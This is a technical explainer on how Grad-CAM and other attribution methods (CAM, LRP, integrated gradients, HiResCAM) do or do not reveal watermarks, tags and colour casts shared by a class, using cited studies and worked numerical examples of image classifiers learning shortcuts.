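# Grad-CAM and other attribution maps as detectors of dataset artifacts: what they show and miss when a class shares a marking

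## What is a class-wide marking, and why do accuracy scores hide it?

An attribution map, or heatmap, shows how much each part of an image supposedly contributed to one output of a classifier. Researchers and engineers often use these maps to look for faults such as a program that diagnoses pneumonia from the hospital's tag on the X-ray and makes little use of the lungs. Grad-CAM, which builds its heatmap from a late layer of the network, is among the most popular methods. Others, such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), trace the output score back to the pixels. Whether any of these methods exposes a tag, watermark or border shared by a whole class of images depends on the network, the images and the person looking at the map.

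### From pixels to a heatmap

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and computes a number, called the class score, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The scores depend on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these weights on labelled images so that the scores agree better with the labels. Training doesn't specify which features of the image should produce that agreement.

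The main experiments on markings have used convolutional networks. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), explains the design with a picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel. A filter is a small block of weights, here 5 × 5 × 3, that slides over the picture. At each position, the layer multiplies the 75 weights by the 75 values beneath them, then adds up the products and a constant. The filter fits into 28 × 28 positions, so it produces a 28 × 28 grid of numbers, called activations. Each filter's grid is a channel, so six filters give six channels, and the next layer runs its own filters over all of them. Filters in the first layer often respond to edges and colour contrasts, while filters in deeper layers, nearer the output, tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters. The last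 convolutional layer is the final one that keeps a spatial grid. Li and colleagues note that transformers, a different design, have taken over in computer vision since 2021, so the older experiments may not carry over to current models.

The gradient of a class score is the rate at which the score changes when one number in the network changes slightly and the others at the same level are held fixed. For a cat score S and a pixel value x, it is ∂S/∂x, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. The simplest attribution map colours each pixel by its gradient. *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, a 2022 interactive essay from Google's PAIR research group, compares this with a cruder method called occlusion, which covers one patch of the picture with a black box, records how the prediction changes, then moves the box and repeats. Occlusion is easy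 to understand, but it is slow and misses effects that appear only when several patches are covered together.

LRP divides the class score itself among the units of each layer, working back from the output to the pixels and keeping the total roughly constant, so each pixel gets a share of the score. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the channels of one layer inside the network. All of these methods produce a number for each place in the image, which a colour scale turns into a heatmap.

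### Two prevalences, four situations

A class-wide marking is a feature that images of a class happen to share because of how they were collected. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives hospital identifiers, image quality and photographers' tags as examples of irrelevant features that models have come to depend on. Some markings sit in a corner, while others, like the colour cast of one laboratory's slides, cover the whole picture, and a person may not notice them. A marking is a spurious feature when it predicts the label in the dataset but has no meaningful connection to the task. Many papers call this a shortcut, and *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) treats "shortcut" and "spurious feature" as largely synonymous.

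How well a marking predicts a class depends on both the share of the class's images that carry it (p) and the share of all other images that carry it (q), so reporting only p is not enough. If 80% of dog photographs have a watermark, the watermark is a good sign of a dog when only 20% of cat photographs have it, but it is uninformative when 80% of them do. With two classes of equal size, a marked image belongs to the class with probability p/(p + q), and a rule that uses only the marking is right in (p + 1 − q)/2 of all cases.

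| Marked in the class (p) | Marked outside it (q) | Chance that a marked image belongs to the class | Accuracy of a rule that reads only the marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 98% | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| 20% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the simplest case, every image of the class carries the marking and no other image does. Google PAIR built an example by putting a watermark on all the cat photographs and none of the dog photographs. The watermark and the cat then predict the label equally well, so nothing in the training data favours learning the cat over the watermark.

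More often only part of the class is marked. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a source tag on about one fifth of the horse photographs in a standard benchmark. The tag is excellent evidence where it appears, but a network that used nothing else would do badly overall. Training therefore favors a network that uses the tag in images that have one and the animal in the rest. This makes the fault harder to find, because most images of the class never trigger it.

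Several classes can also share a marking. Suppose a dataset has ten equally large classes of animal, and every photograph in three of them comes from one agency that stamps its name on its pictures. The stamp cannot separate those three classes from one another, but it rules out the other seven. A program that used only the stamp and guessed at random among the remaining classes would be right 20% of the time, against 10% for blind guessing. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia detector that could identify the hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan. Because hospitals differ in how many of their patients have pneumonia, such a token can change the odds of pneumonia even if it appears on scans of both sick and healthy patients.

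Finally, the marking may be equally common in all classes, so that it gives no information about the label. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) created this situation in *Feature salience* by putting a translucent watermark on half of all cat and half of all dog photographs. They also made a version with the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. A network may still respond to an uninformative marking, because when a watermark lies across an animal, the network may do better by detecting and discounting it.

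### Why a held-out split hides the problem

Developers normally set aside some of their labelled images before training and measure accuracy on those. This tests whether the network has merely memorised its training set. But the held-out images come from the same collection, and a random split leaves the marking about equally common in both parts.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of zebras, all with a watermark, and 1,000 of horses, all without. A random split puts 800 of each in the training set and holds out 200 of each. If a network learns only that a watermark means zebra and no watermark means horse, it classifies all 400 held-out images correctly, for an accuracy of 100%. Removing the watermark from the 200 held-out zebras makes the network label them all as horses. It still gets the 200 horses right, so overall accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, and accuracy on zebras is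 zero. Adding the watermark to the horses as well makes the network get all 400 images wrong.

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, ran this experiment with real photographs and networks. They put watermarks in a random corner of zebra images, left the horse images in the training set unmarked, and varied the share of zebras with a watermark. At the highest share, accuracy was 100% on the watermarked test set and 50% on the clean one, which matched the arithmetic. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until more than a quarter of the zebras carried a watermark, and at about that point the gap between the two test sets was 3.6 percentage points. A developer could easily attribute such a small gap to chance, and could not measure it without a clean test set.

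A random split draws the training and test sets from the same source, making them independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Geirhos and colleagues use a toy example to show why accuracy on such a test set can hide the rule a network has learned. The network must tell stars from moons in a dataset where stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve the task, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three pass an i.i.d. test, so a high score doesn't show which one the network uses. A simple fully connected network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved to new corners. Only images that differ systematically from the training data can expose such a rule.

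A few exceptions to a marking do little to expose it in a small dataset, as Delzer and Bender (2026) show in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They trained a network to recognise smiling faces. Every face had a watermark, but it was opaque on 98% of the smiling faces and on 2% of the others. Accuracy was 94.0% on the 200 validation images, which had the same imbalance. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of smile and watermark, it was 51.3% overall and 7.3% in the worst of the four groups. Validation accuracy stayed high because only four validation images broke the pattern, so getting all four wrong would lower it by just two percentage points. On tissue slides from two hospitals, where the task was to spot breast cancer metastases and the marking was a difference in colour, accuracy was 99.0% on validation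 and 55.3% on the balanced test.

The same prevalences can produce different degrees of reliance on the spurious feature. When Delzer and Bender used hair colour as the task and the person's gender as the spurious feature, again at 98% and 2%, validation accuracy was 92.0% and the average over the four groups was still 72.7%. They attribute this to networks' tendency to use simple features, since gender is complicated to extract from a face and a watermark's opacity is simple. Class-wide markings are mostly simple, so it is risky to rely on the network to prefer the object.

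Networks that rely on a marking can even score higher on held-out images than networks that don't. Clark and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dog gets a higher dog score than a randomly chosen cat (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Networks trained with the watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats scored 0.92 on held-out images with the same imbalance. Networks trained without watermarks scored 0.85 on those images, so a developer relying on that test would pick the networks that use the watermark. But those networks did worse than the others on photographs without watermarks (0.86 against 0.90) and on images with the watermark on half of each class (0.79 against 0.87).

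Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually reading its questioner's body language, as the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed (*Clever Hans*, 1911). The horse answered correctly as long as it could see a questioner who knew the answer, and the classifier is similarly correct as long as the marking and the label go together.

### Reliance, display and interpretation

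If accuracy cannot reveal the marking, a heatmap might. But "the heatmap found the watermark" runs together three questions that have separate answers.

A model relies on the marking if its output changes when someone adds or removes the marking and leaves the rest of the image alone. Establishing this doesn't require a heatmap. The zebra networks' collapse on clean images is sufficient evidence that they relied on the marking.

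An attribution map may not show the marking even when the model relies on it. Google PAIR trained a model on data in which half the cats had a watermark. The model mistook many unmarked cats for dogs, probably because the watermark was missing, but very few of the maps highlighted the corner where it would have been. Google PAIR acknowledges in a footnote that some of those errors may have come from poor training instead. Maps can also highlight a marking that the model does not rely on. Clark and colleagues tested five attribution methods, not including Grad-CAM, and found that watermarks stood out in the maps even for networks trained on images without them.

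A viewer can draw the wrong conclusion from an attribution map. One of Google PAIR's demonstration models classifies animals by their colour, but its maps highlight the face and body. That is what a viewer hopes to see, so the viewer may well approve a faulty model. The choice of images matters just as much. Delzer and Bender point out that sensible-looking maps for some images do not show that a model is sound, since those images may not contain the spurious feature. If a fifth of a class carries a tag, someone who inspects ten random images from that class has about a one in ten chance of seeing no tag.

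## How does Grad-CAM turn the last convolutional layer into a heatmap?

Grad-CAM extends class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). Grad-CAM works on almost any convolutional network, whereas CAM requires the network to end in a particular way. Where both work, they produce the same heatmap.

### Class activation mapping

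The last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids of activations, one per channel. Older networks such as AlexNet and VGG pass these activations through several fully connected layers, where every unit takes input from all the units in the previous layer. This mixes the positions together, so the units no longer correspond to places in the image. CAM requires a network that instead replaces each channel's grid with its average, which is called global average pooling, and then uses one linear layer to compute a weighted sum of the averages for each class.

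Let Aₖ(i, j) be the activation of channel k in row i and column j, Z the number of cells in the grid, and wₖ the weight that connects channel k to the class. The class score is

S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

and the class activation map is

M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j).

Each cell's value is therefore the sum of its activations, each multiplied by its channel's weight. If a channel responds to watermarks and has a large weight for "horse", the horse map is bright wherever the watermark lies. The last step is to enlarge the grid to the size of the image. Zhou and colleagues sum each channel instead of averaging it as in the formula above, which changes only the scale. They also set the output layer's constant term, the bias, to zero because it hardly affected accuracy.

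To use CAM on AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet, Zhou and colleagues had to remove the final layers, add a new convolutional layer and a pooling step, and retrain on 1.3 million images. VGG's error rate rose from 31.2% to 33.4%, and AlexNet's from 42.6% to 51.1%. Adding two more convolutional layers to AlexNet brought its error rate down to 44.9%. For someone who suspects that a network relies on a marking, the retraining matters more than the lost accuracy, because the map describes the rebuilt network, which may rely on different features from the one in use.

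### The steps of Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to rebuild the network. Their method, gradient-weighted class activation mapping, replaces the weights of the output layer with gradients, which a backward pass can supply whatever layers come after the convolutions. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network. Keep the activations Aₖ of the last convolutional layer and the class score S, before the network converts its scores into probabilities.
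2. Run a backward pass from S to that layer, which gives the gradient ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) for every activation.
3. Average the gradients over each channel's grid to get one weight per channel: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j).
4. Add up the channels with these weights and set negative results to zero: L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)).
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values smoothly, and colour the result.

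The weight αₖ is the effect on the score of a small increase at one position in channel k, averaged over all positions. Grad-CAM uses this weight as a fixed multiplier, which treats the rest of the network as linear. If an increase matters more at one position than at another, averaging the gradients hides that difference and can make the map highlight places that the network did not use, as Draelos and Carin showed in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020).

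Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because they expected it to offer the "best compromise between high-level semantics and detailed spatial information". Earlier layers respond to simpler patterns, and the fully connected layers that follow don't preserve spatial positions. The formulas also work on earlier convolutional layers, and in the final version of the paper, from 2019, they tried this on several networks. The maps for "tiger cat" located the cat less well the closer the layer was to the input. However, a late layer gives a coarse map. VGG's grid has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to a square of 16 × 16 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide.

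Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero so that the heatmap shows only what raises the score, and because negative areas probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the error rate in locating objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%.

Both of these design choices are justified by how well the map locates the object, a standard poorly suited to detecting markings. If a network recognises horses by a watermark, an accurate map should highlight the watermark, not the horse. Draelos and Carin argue more generally that overlap with the object cannot measure whether an explanation is correct, because the network may not be using the object.

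### A worked example with four cells

In a small example network with global average pooling, the last convolutional layer has two channels on a 2 × 2 grid. Channel 1 responds to a marking in the bottom-right corner, with an activation of 4. Channel 2 responds to an animal across the top, with an activation of 2 in each top cell. All other activations are zero. The weights for the class are 3 for channel 1 and 1 for channel 2, and the bias is zero.

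Each channel's activations add up to 4, so each channel's average is 1 and the class score is 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. Raising any activation in channel 1 by 1 raises that channel's average by 0.25 and the score by 0.75. The gradient is therefore 0.75 at all four positions, and its average is also 0.75. For channel 2, both are 0.25.

| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Grad-CAM value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (animal) | 0 | 2 | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 |
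| Top right (animal) | 0 | 2 | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 |
| Bottom left (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right (marking) | 4 | 0 | 0.75 × 4 = 3 |

The four values add up to the score of 4, and the marking accounts for three quarters of it. If channel 1 were set to zero and nothing else changed, the score would drop by exactly 3. Erasing the marking from the photograph could change the score by a somewhat different amount, because the new pixels in that corner might also change channel 2.

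The same division holds for every network of this design. Because pooling treats all positions alike, the gradient is wₖ/Z everywhere in channel k, and averaging it loses nothing. So αₖ = wₖ/Z, and before the removal of negative values

Σᵢⱼ L(i, j) = Σᵢⱼ Σₖ (wₖ/Z) Aₖ(i, j) = S.

If the output layer has a bias, the cells add up to the score minus the bias, which isn't tied to any location in the image. CAM's map for the example has values of 12 on the marking and 2 on each animal cell. These are four times Grad-CAM's values, but the heatmaps look the same once both are scaled to the same range. Draelos and Carin list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet among the networks with this ending. For the standard forms of these networks, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer therefore divides the class score, minus any bias, exactly among the cells. This exact division is not guaranteed for VGG, which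 has several fully connected layers.

Two ordinary processing steps can hide part of the division. Suppose a second class has weights of −2 for channel 1 and 2 for channel 2, so that the marking counts against it. That class's score is −2 + 2 = 0, and its map has −2 on the marking and 1 on each animal cell. Removing the negative values leaves only the animal visible, so the map no longer shows that the marking cancelled all the evidence from the animal.

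The other step sets the colour scale, usually by rescaling each map so that its highest value is 1. An image with activations a tenth as strong would have a score of 0.4 and the same heatmap. The colours therefore show how the positive part of one score divides among the cells, but not whether the class had the highest score.

### Methods that score pixels

Grad-CAM traces the class score back only to the last convolutional layer. Other methods continue back to the image and give every pixel a value, which allows finer maps but causes different problems.

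The plain gradient method in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) approximates the class score S near a given image by a linear function of the pixels, whose coefficients are the gradients ∂S/∂x. Each pixel in the map gets the largest absolute gradient among its three colour channels. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, so it can miss a feature that matters a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason that the output is 1. A marking strong enough to push the score onto a flat region like this could be almost invisible in a gradient map.

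**SmoothGrad.** Gradient maps also tend to look like scattered dots. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the gradient at a pixel can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. They make many copies of the image, add random noise to each, compute a gradient map for each noisy copy, and average the maps. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 copies brought little visible improvement. They had no correct maps to compare the results with, so they judged them by eye, and a map that looks cleaner doesn't necessarily describe the network more accurately.

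**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues deal with the plateau by adding up gradients along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline image x′, usually all black, to the actual image x, and the value for pixel i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt.

In the plateau example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so x = 2 receives 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in output. In general, the values add up to the image's score minus the baseline's score. The method takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per image. Several sets of mathematical requirements lead to this formula, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each set fixes the type of method and the path in advance. A pixel that equals its baseline value gets zero, so with a black baseline the method can never highlight a black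 border or stamp.

Most convolutional networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero. In an ordinary backward pass, the gradient goes through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive. **Guided backpropagation**, from *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), also blocks every negative gradient. The result is no longer a true gradient, but it makes very sharp pictures. Selvaraju and colleagues found that these pictures depend little on the class, with nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" on the same photograph. To get fine detail in the right region, they proposed multiplying guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, a combination called Guided Grad-CAM. They also compared the methods with occlusion on 2,510 images. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same ordering of regions and 0 means no relation, was 0.168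 for guided backpropagation and 0.254 for Grad-CAM, which is still weak agreement.

Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions* (2015). Under its basic rule, each unit divides its share of the class score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. A unit with a share of 8 whose inputs contributed 3 and 1 passes back 6 and 2. In the four-cell example, this rule gives 3 to the marking and 0.5 to each animal cell, as Grad-CAM does, and LRP then carries those amounts on to the pixels. The rule fails when the contributions add up to zero, so practical versions modify it. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy, so a result from one version may not hold for another. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different maps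 for two networks with identical outputs on every image. The same objection applies to Grad-CAM, which also depends on activations inside the network.

### The randomisation checks

Researchers had many attribution methods and no correct maps to compare them with, so they had often chosen by appearance. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend at all on what the network has learned. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using a classifier, produces pictures very similar to some attribution maps.

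The parameter test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. Adebayo and colleagues did this cumulatively, from the output layer down to the input, and also one layer at a time. They randomised Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, in 17 stages. The label test compares maps from a network trained on the true labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. The network trained on shuffled labels can memorise its training images but cannot learn any real connection between images and classes, so its maps should differ from the other network's.

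Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps stayed the same however many layers of the network were random. On an X-ray of a hand, guided backpropagation gave nearly indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate bone age and for one whose weights were all random. The detail that makes Guided Grad-CAM attractive comes from guided backpropagation, so it can look just as convincing on an untrained network.

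Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values stopped resembling the original almost at once. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same early loss of resemblance. The outline survives because the formula multiplies by the pixel values, which puts the image itself into the map. LRP can have a similar problem. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), LRP maps still showed a bird after several blocks of a VGG network were randomised.

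Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test more clearly on some measures than on others. On Inception v3, its maps before and after randomisation scored high on structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures are, and their scores were close to those of the methods that failed. Any two smooth maps enlarged from a small grid may score high on this measure. Adebayo and colleagues judged that Grad-CAM passed based on the visible changes in its maps and on the other measures.

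Later work has also weakened the case against the methods that failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label, which is close to the case of an animal and a watermark. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label and gave visibly different maps for a random network. The outcome of the parameter test therefore depends partly on the images, and failing it on ordinary photographs does not prove a method useless everywhere. Researchers still use the test on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

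A pass shows that the map depends on what the network has learned, but not that the network uses the bright areas. A program that turned the network's weights into a pattern of random dots would pass the parameter test, since new weights would give new dots, but its maps wouldn't show which areas the network uses. Adebayo and colleagues also planted no markings in their images, so their results don't show whether Grad-CAM would reveal one.

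## What does a view of the last layer leave out?

In a network with global average pooling, Grad-CAM divides the class score exactly among the cells of the last convolutional layer. This is of limited help in finding markings because the cells are large, each depends on pixels well outside its own square, and each value combines hundreds of channels. In networks without such pooling, the division itself can be wrong. Grad-CAM also sets negative values to zero, which removes whatever counted against the class.

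### Cells larger than the marking

ResNet-50's last grid has 7 × 7 cells, compared with 14 × 14 in VGG-16, so each of its cells corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. Suppose a hospital's X-rays are 2,240 pixels wide and carry a label of 400 × 120 pixels. Shrinking an X-ray to a width of 224 pixels reduces the label to 40 × 12, which is the area of nearly two cells in VGG-16 but less than half a cell in ResNet-50.

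Enlarging the map blurs the label further. Bilinear interpolation turns a single bright ResNet-50 cell, away from the edges, into a spot 64 pixels wide that fades toward its edges. The spot is easy to interpret if the label sits alone in a black corner. But if a photographer's tag lies beside a horse's hoof, the spot covers both, and a viewer will probably attribute the prediction to the hoof.

In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) use this limit to estimate how large a target must be for the peak of the map to locate it reliably. A target that covers a fraction ρ of the image occupies about ρHW cells of an H × W grid. They estimate that it must span about two cells in each direction, or four in all. That means 64 × 64 pixels (8% of the image) for ResNet-50 and 32 × 32 pixels (2%) for VGG-16.

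They tested the rule on a network that classifies brain scans by type of tumour with 97.9% accuracy and has a final grid of 8 × 8 cells. Pituitary tumours covered 1.41% of the image on average, or 0.9 of a cell. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the tumour in 1.3% of the 300 scans, about as often as a random point would. Meningiomas covered about three cells, and the brightest point fell inside them in 46.9% of scans. Size does not explain everything, because gliomas covered 2.5 cells but contained the brightest point in only 9.4% of scans. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the network may use the swelling around a glioma, in which case a peak outside the tumour would be correct.

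### Evidence from outside the cell

A ResNet-50 cell's value fills a 32 × 32 pixel square in the heatmap, but the cell's receptive field, the area of the image that can affect its activations, is much larger. A 3 × 3 filter in the first layer covers 3 pixels across, and a second such layer extends this to 5. Each pooling step doubles the distance between neighbouring cells, so every later filter widens the field by twice as much as before. By the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the field is 196 pixels across.

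ResNet-50 has a receptive field 483 pixels wide, according to the *receptive field* code library that accompanies *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). This is more than twice the width of the image, so every cell in the final grid can depend on every pixel. A cell over a horse's head may therefore be bright partly because of a tag in the corner.

*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) showed that influence on a cell is concentrated at the centre of its receptive field and falls off roughly like a bell curve, so the effective area is only a fraction of the theoretical one. A bright cell is therefore reasonable evidence that something near it mattered, but much weaker evidence that a particular tag, hoof or patch of grass under it did.

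### One number for overlapping evidence

Grad-CAM adds up all the channels in a cell, so the map cannot separate a marking from an object in the same place. Suppose two networks each have one channel for a watermark and one for an animal. In a photograph where the watermark lies across the animal, both channels are active in the same cell and zero elsewhere. In the first network, the watermark channel contributes 3 to the score and the animal channel 1. In the second, these contributions are reversed. The cell's value is 4 in both networks, so their heatmaps are identical, but switching off the watermark channel would remove three quarters of the first network's score and only one quarter of the second's.

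A colour cast is even harder to see, because it covers the whole image. Suppose a 2 × 2 map has values of 0.5 on two animal cells and 0 on two background cells. A channel that responds to the cast everywhere adds 1 to each cell, giving 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 1. The cast accounts for 4 of the 5 points in the score. Dividing by the highest value gives a map with a bright animal on a fairly bright background. Some programs first subtract the lowest value, as Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues do for their own maps, and this removes the cast from the map. The values become 1, 1, 0 and 0, the same as for a network that used only the animal.

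Blur causes a similar problem because it changes activations mainly where the image has fine detail, which in many photographs is on the object. A network that recognised a class by the blur in its photographs could therefore produce a heatmap centred on the object. Finer cells or better weights would not solve this, since the object and the marking occupy the same pixels. Separating them requires looking at the channels individually or changing the image.

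### When averaging reverses the evidence

A network that feeds the last grid into a fully connected layer without global average pooling has a separate weight for each position. It can learn to treat lettering in the top-left corner, where one agency puts its stamp, as evidence for a class and lettering elsewhere as evidence against it.

Suppose one channel responds to lettering. Its gradient is +4 in the top-left cell and −1 in the other three, so the average is (4 − 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = 0.25. A photograph has faint lettering at the top left, with an activation of 1, and bold lettering at the bottom right, with an activation of 3.

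| Cell | Gradient | Activation | True contribution | Grad-CAM value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | +4 | 1 | +4 | 0.25 |
| Top right | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | −1 | 3 | −3 | 0.75 |

Grad-CAM makes the bottom-right lettering three times as bright as the stamp, although only the stamp raised the score and the lettering lowered it. In this example, both columns of values add up to 1, so checking the total against the score would not reveal the mistake.

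Draelos and Carin proposed HiResCAM to fix this. It multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position, and only then adds up the channels:

H(i, j) = Σₖ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j).

In the example this gives +4 and −3, the true contributions. If the network has a single fully connected layer after the last convolutional layer, the gradient at each position is the weight for that position, so HiResCAM's values are the terms that the network adds to the bias to get the score.

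That guarantee covers few commonly used networks. In networks with global average pooling, such as ResNet, HiResCAM at the last layer gives the same heatmap as Grad-CAM. In VGG, which has several fully connected layers, HiResCAM can differ from Grad-CAM but has no guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't hold at earlier layers. To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin had to build versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling.

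On those versions, Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions for all 20 classes of object. Draelos and Carin also showed crowd workers pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and class. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be larger, smoother and more focused on the named object. For dogs, they rated Grad-CAM's map as more focused on the dog in 53% of answers and HiResCAM's in 26%. This is worrying for anyone looking for markings, because the less accurate map looked more reassuring. For one photograph, Grad-CAM's map made it look as if the network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM also highlighted other parts of the scene. Grad-CAM's error can also make a sound network look faulty. On chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

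Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, produced the same error in a more controlled test. They arranged four photographs in a square, ran each through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own output layer. The top-left and bottom-right photographs showed the same class, but only the top-left one could affect the score they were explaining. Grad-CAM highlighted both. It may therefore also highlight two identical stamps in an image when the network uses only one.

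### Maps of a region the network cannot use

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested whether this happens in a realistic network. They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16, which left a final grid of 14 × 14 cells. They then fixed at zero every weight in the first fully connected layer that was connected to the bottom nine rows of the grid. By working back through the receptive fields, they found that the pixels that could no longer affect any class score were the bottom 54 rows of the image, or 24% of its area.

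After training, the network's first guess was still right for 66.5% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the blocked weights. Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of 100 test images, each showing two animals of the same class, with one of them in the unusable strip. They made one set by joining slices of two ImageNet photographs and the other with an image generator, which avoided the visible seam.

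They scored each map by dividing the Euclidean norm of its values in the strip (the square root of the sum of their squares) by the norm of the whole map and multiplying by 100. The correct score is 0, and a uniform map would score about 49.

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
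| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Every method except HiResCAM gives each channel a single weight for the whole grid. If a channel detects fur and the network uses fur in the upper part of the image, the channel gets a positive weight, so the map also highlights fur in the strip. Grad-CAM put much less in the strip than a uniform map would, so its maps were misleading but not arbitrary. Still, someone checking a dataset with captions along the bottom edge could mistake even moderate highlighting there for proof that the network uses the captions.

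Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analyzed a simpler network with one convolutional layer, one pooling step and one linear layer, in which half of the grid is disconnected and the remaining weights are random. They proved that with more than 20 channels, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image isn't black, including in the disconnected half. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the sum of the channels in an untrained network is as likely to be negative as positive, and setting negative values to zero is enough to make the average positive. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, which appeared at IJCAI in 2025, reports the same theorem and scores without new experiments.

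Despite its perfect score, HiResCAM's map can still be wrong about pixels, because the method is exact only for the cells of the grid, and the step from cells to pixels is a guess. The map was blank over the bottom 61% of the image because that is roughly where the grid had zero weights, but only the bottom 24% could not affect the score. The band between them, more than a third of the image, could still change the score through the wide receptive fields of the cells above it, so a tag there could affect the prediction without showing up on the map.

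### Missing markings and negative evidence

If a network has learned that horses come with a tag, it may misclassify a horse without one. Grad-CAM is poorly suited to explaining that mistake. In the small network from the previous section's four-cell example, the tag contributes 3 to the horse score and the animal contributes 1. A competing class, "zebra", scores 2 with or without the tag.

| | Horse with the tag | Horse without the tag |
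|---|---|---|
| Horse score | 4 | 1 |
| Zebra score | 2 | 2 |
| Prediction | Horse | Zebra |
| Horse map, animal cells | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Horse map, corner cell | 3 | 0 |

The missing tag changed the prediction, but the horse map for the untagged photograph shows only the animal. After rescaling, the animal cells have the maximum brightness, and nothing in the map shows that the prediction also depends on the tag. Keeping the negative values would not reveal this, because the tag's channel has an activation of zero and so adds nothing to the map, whatever its weight.

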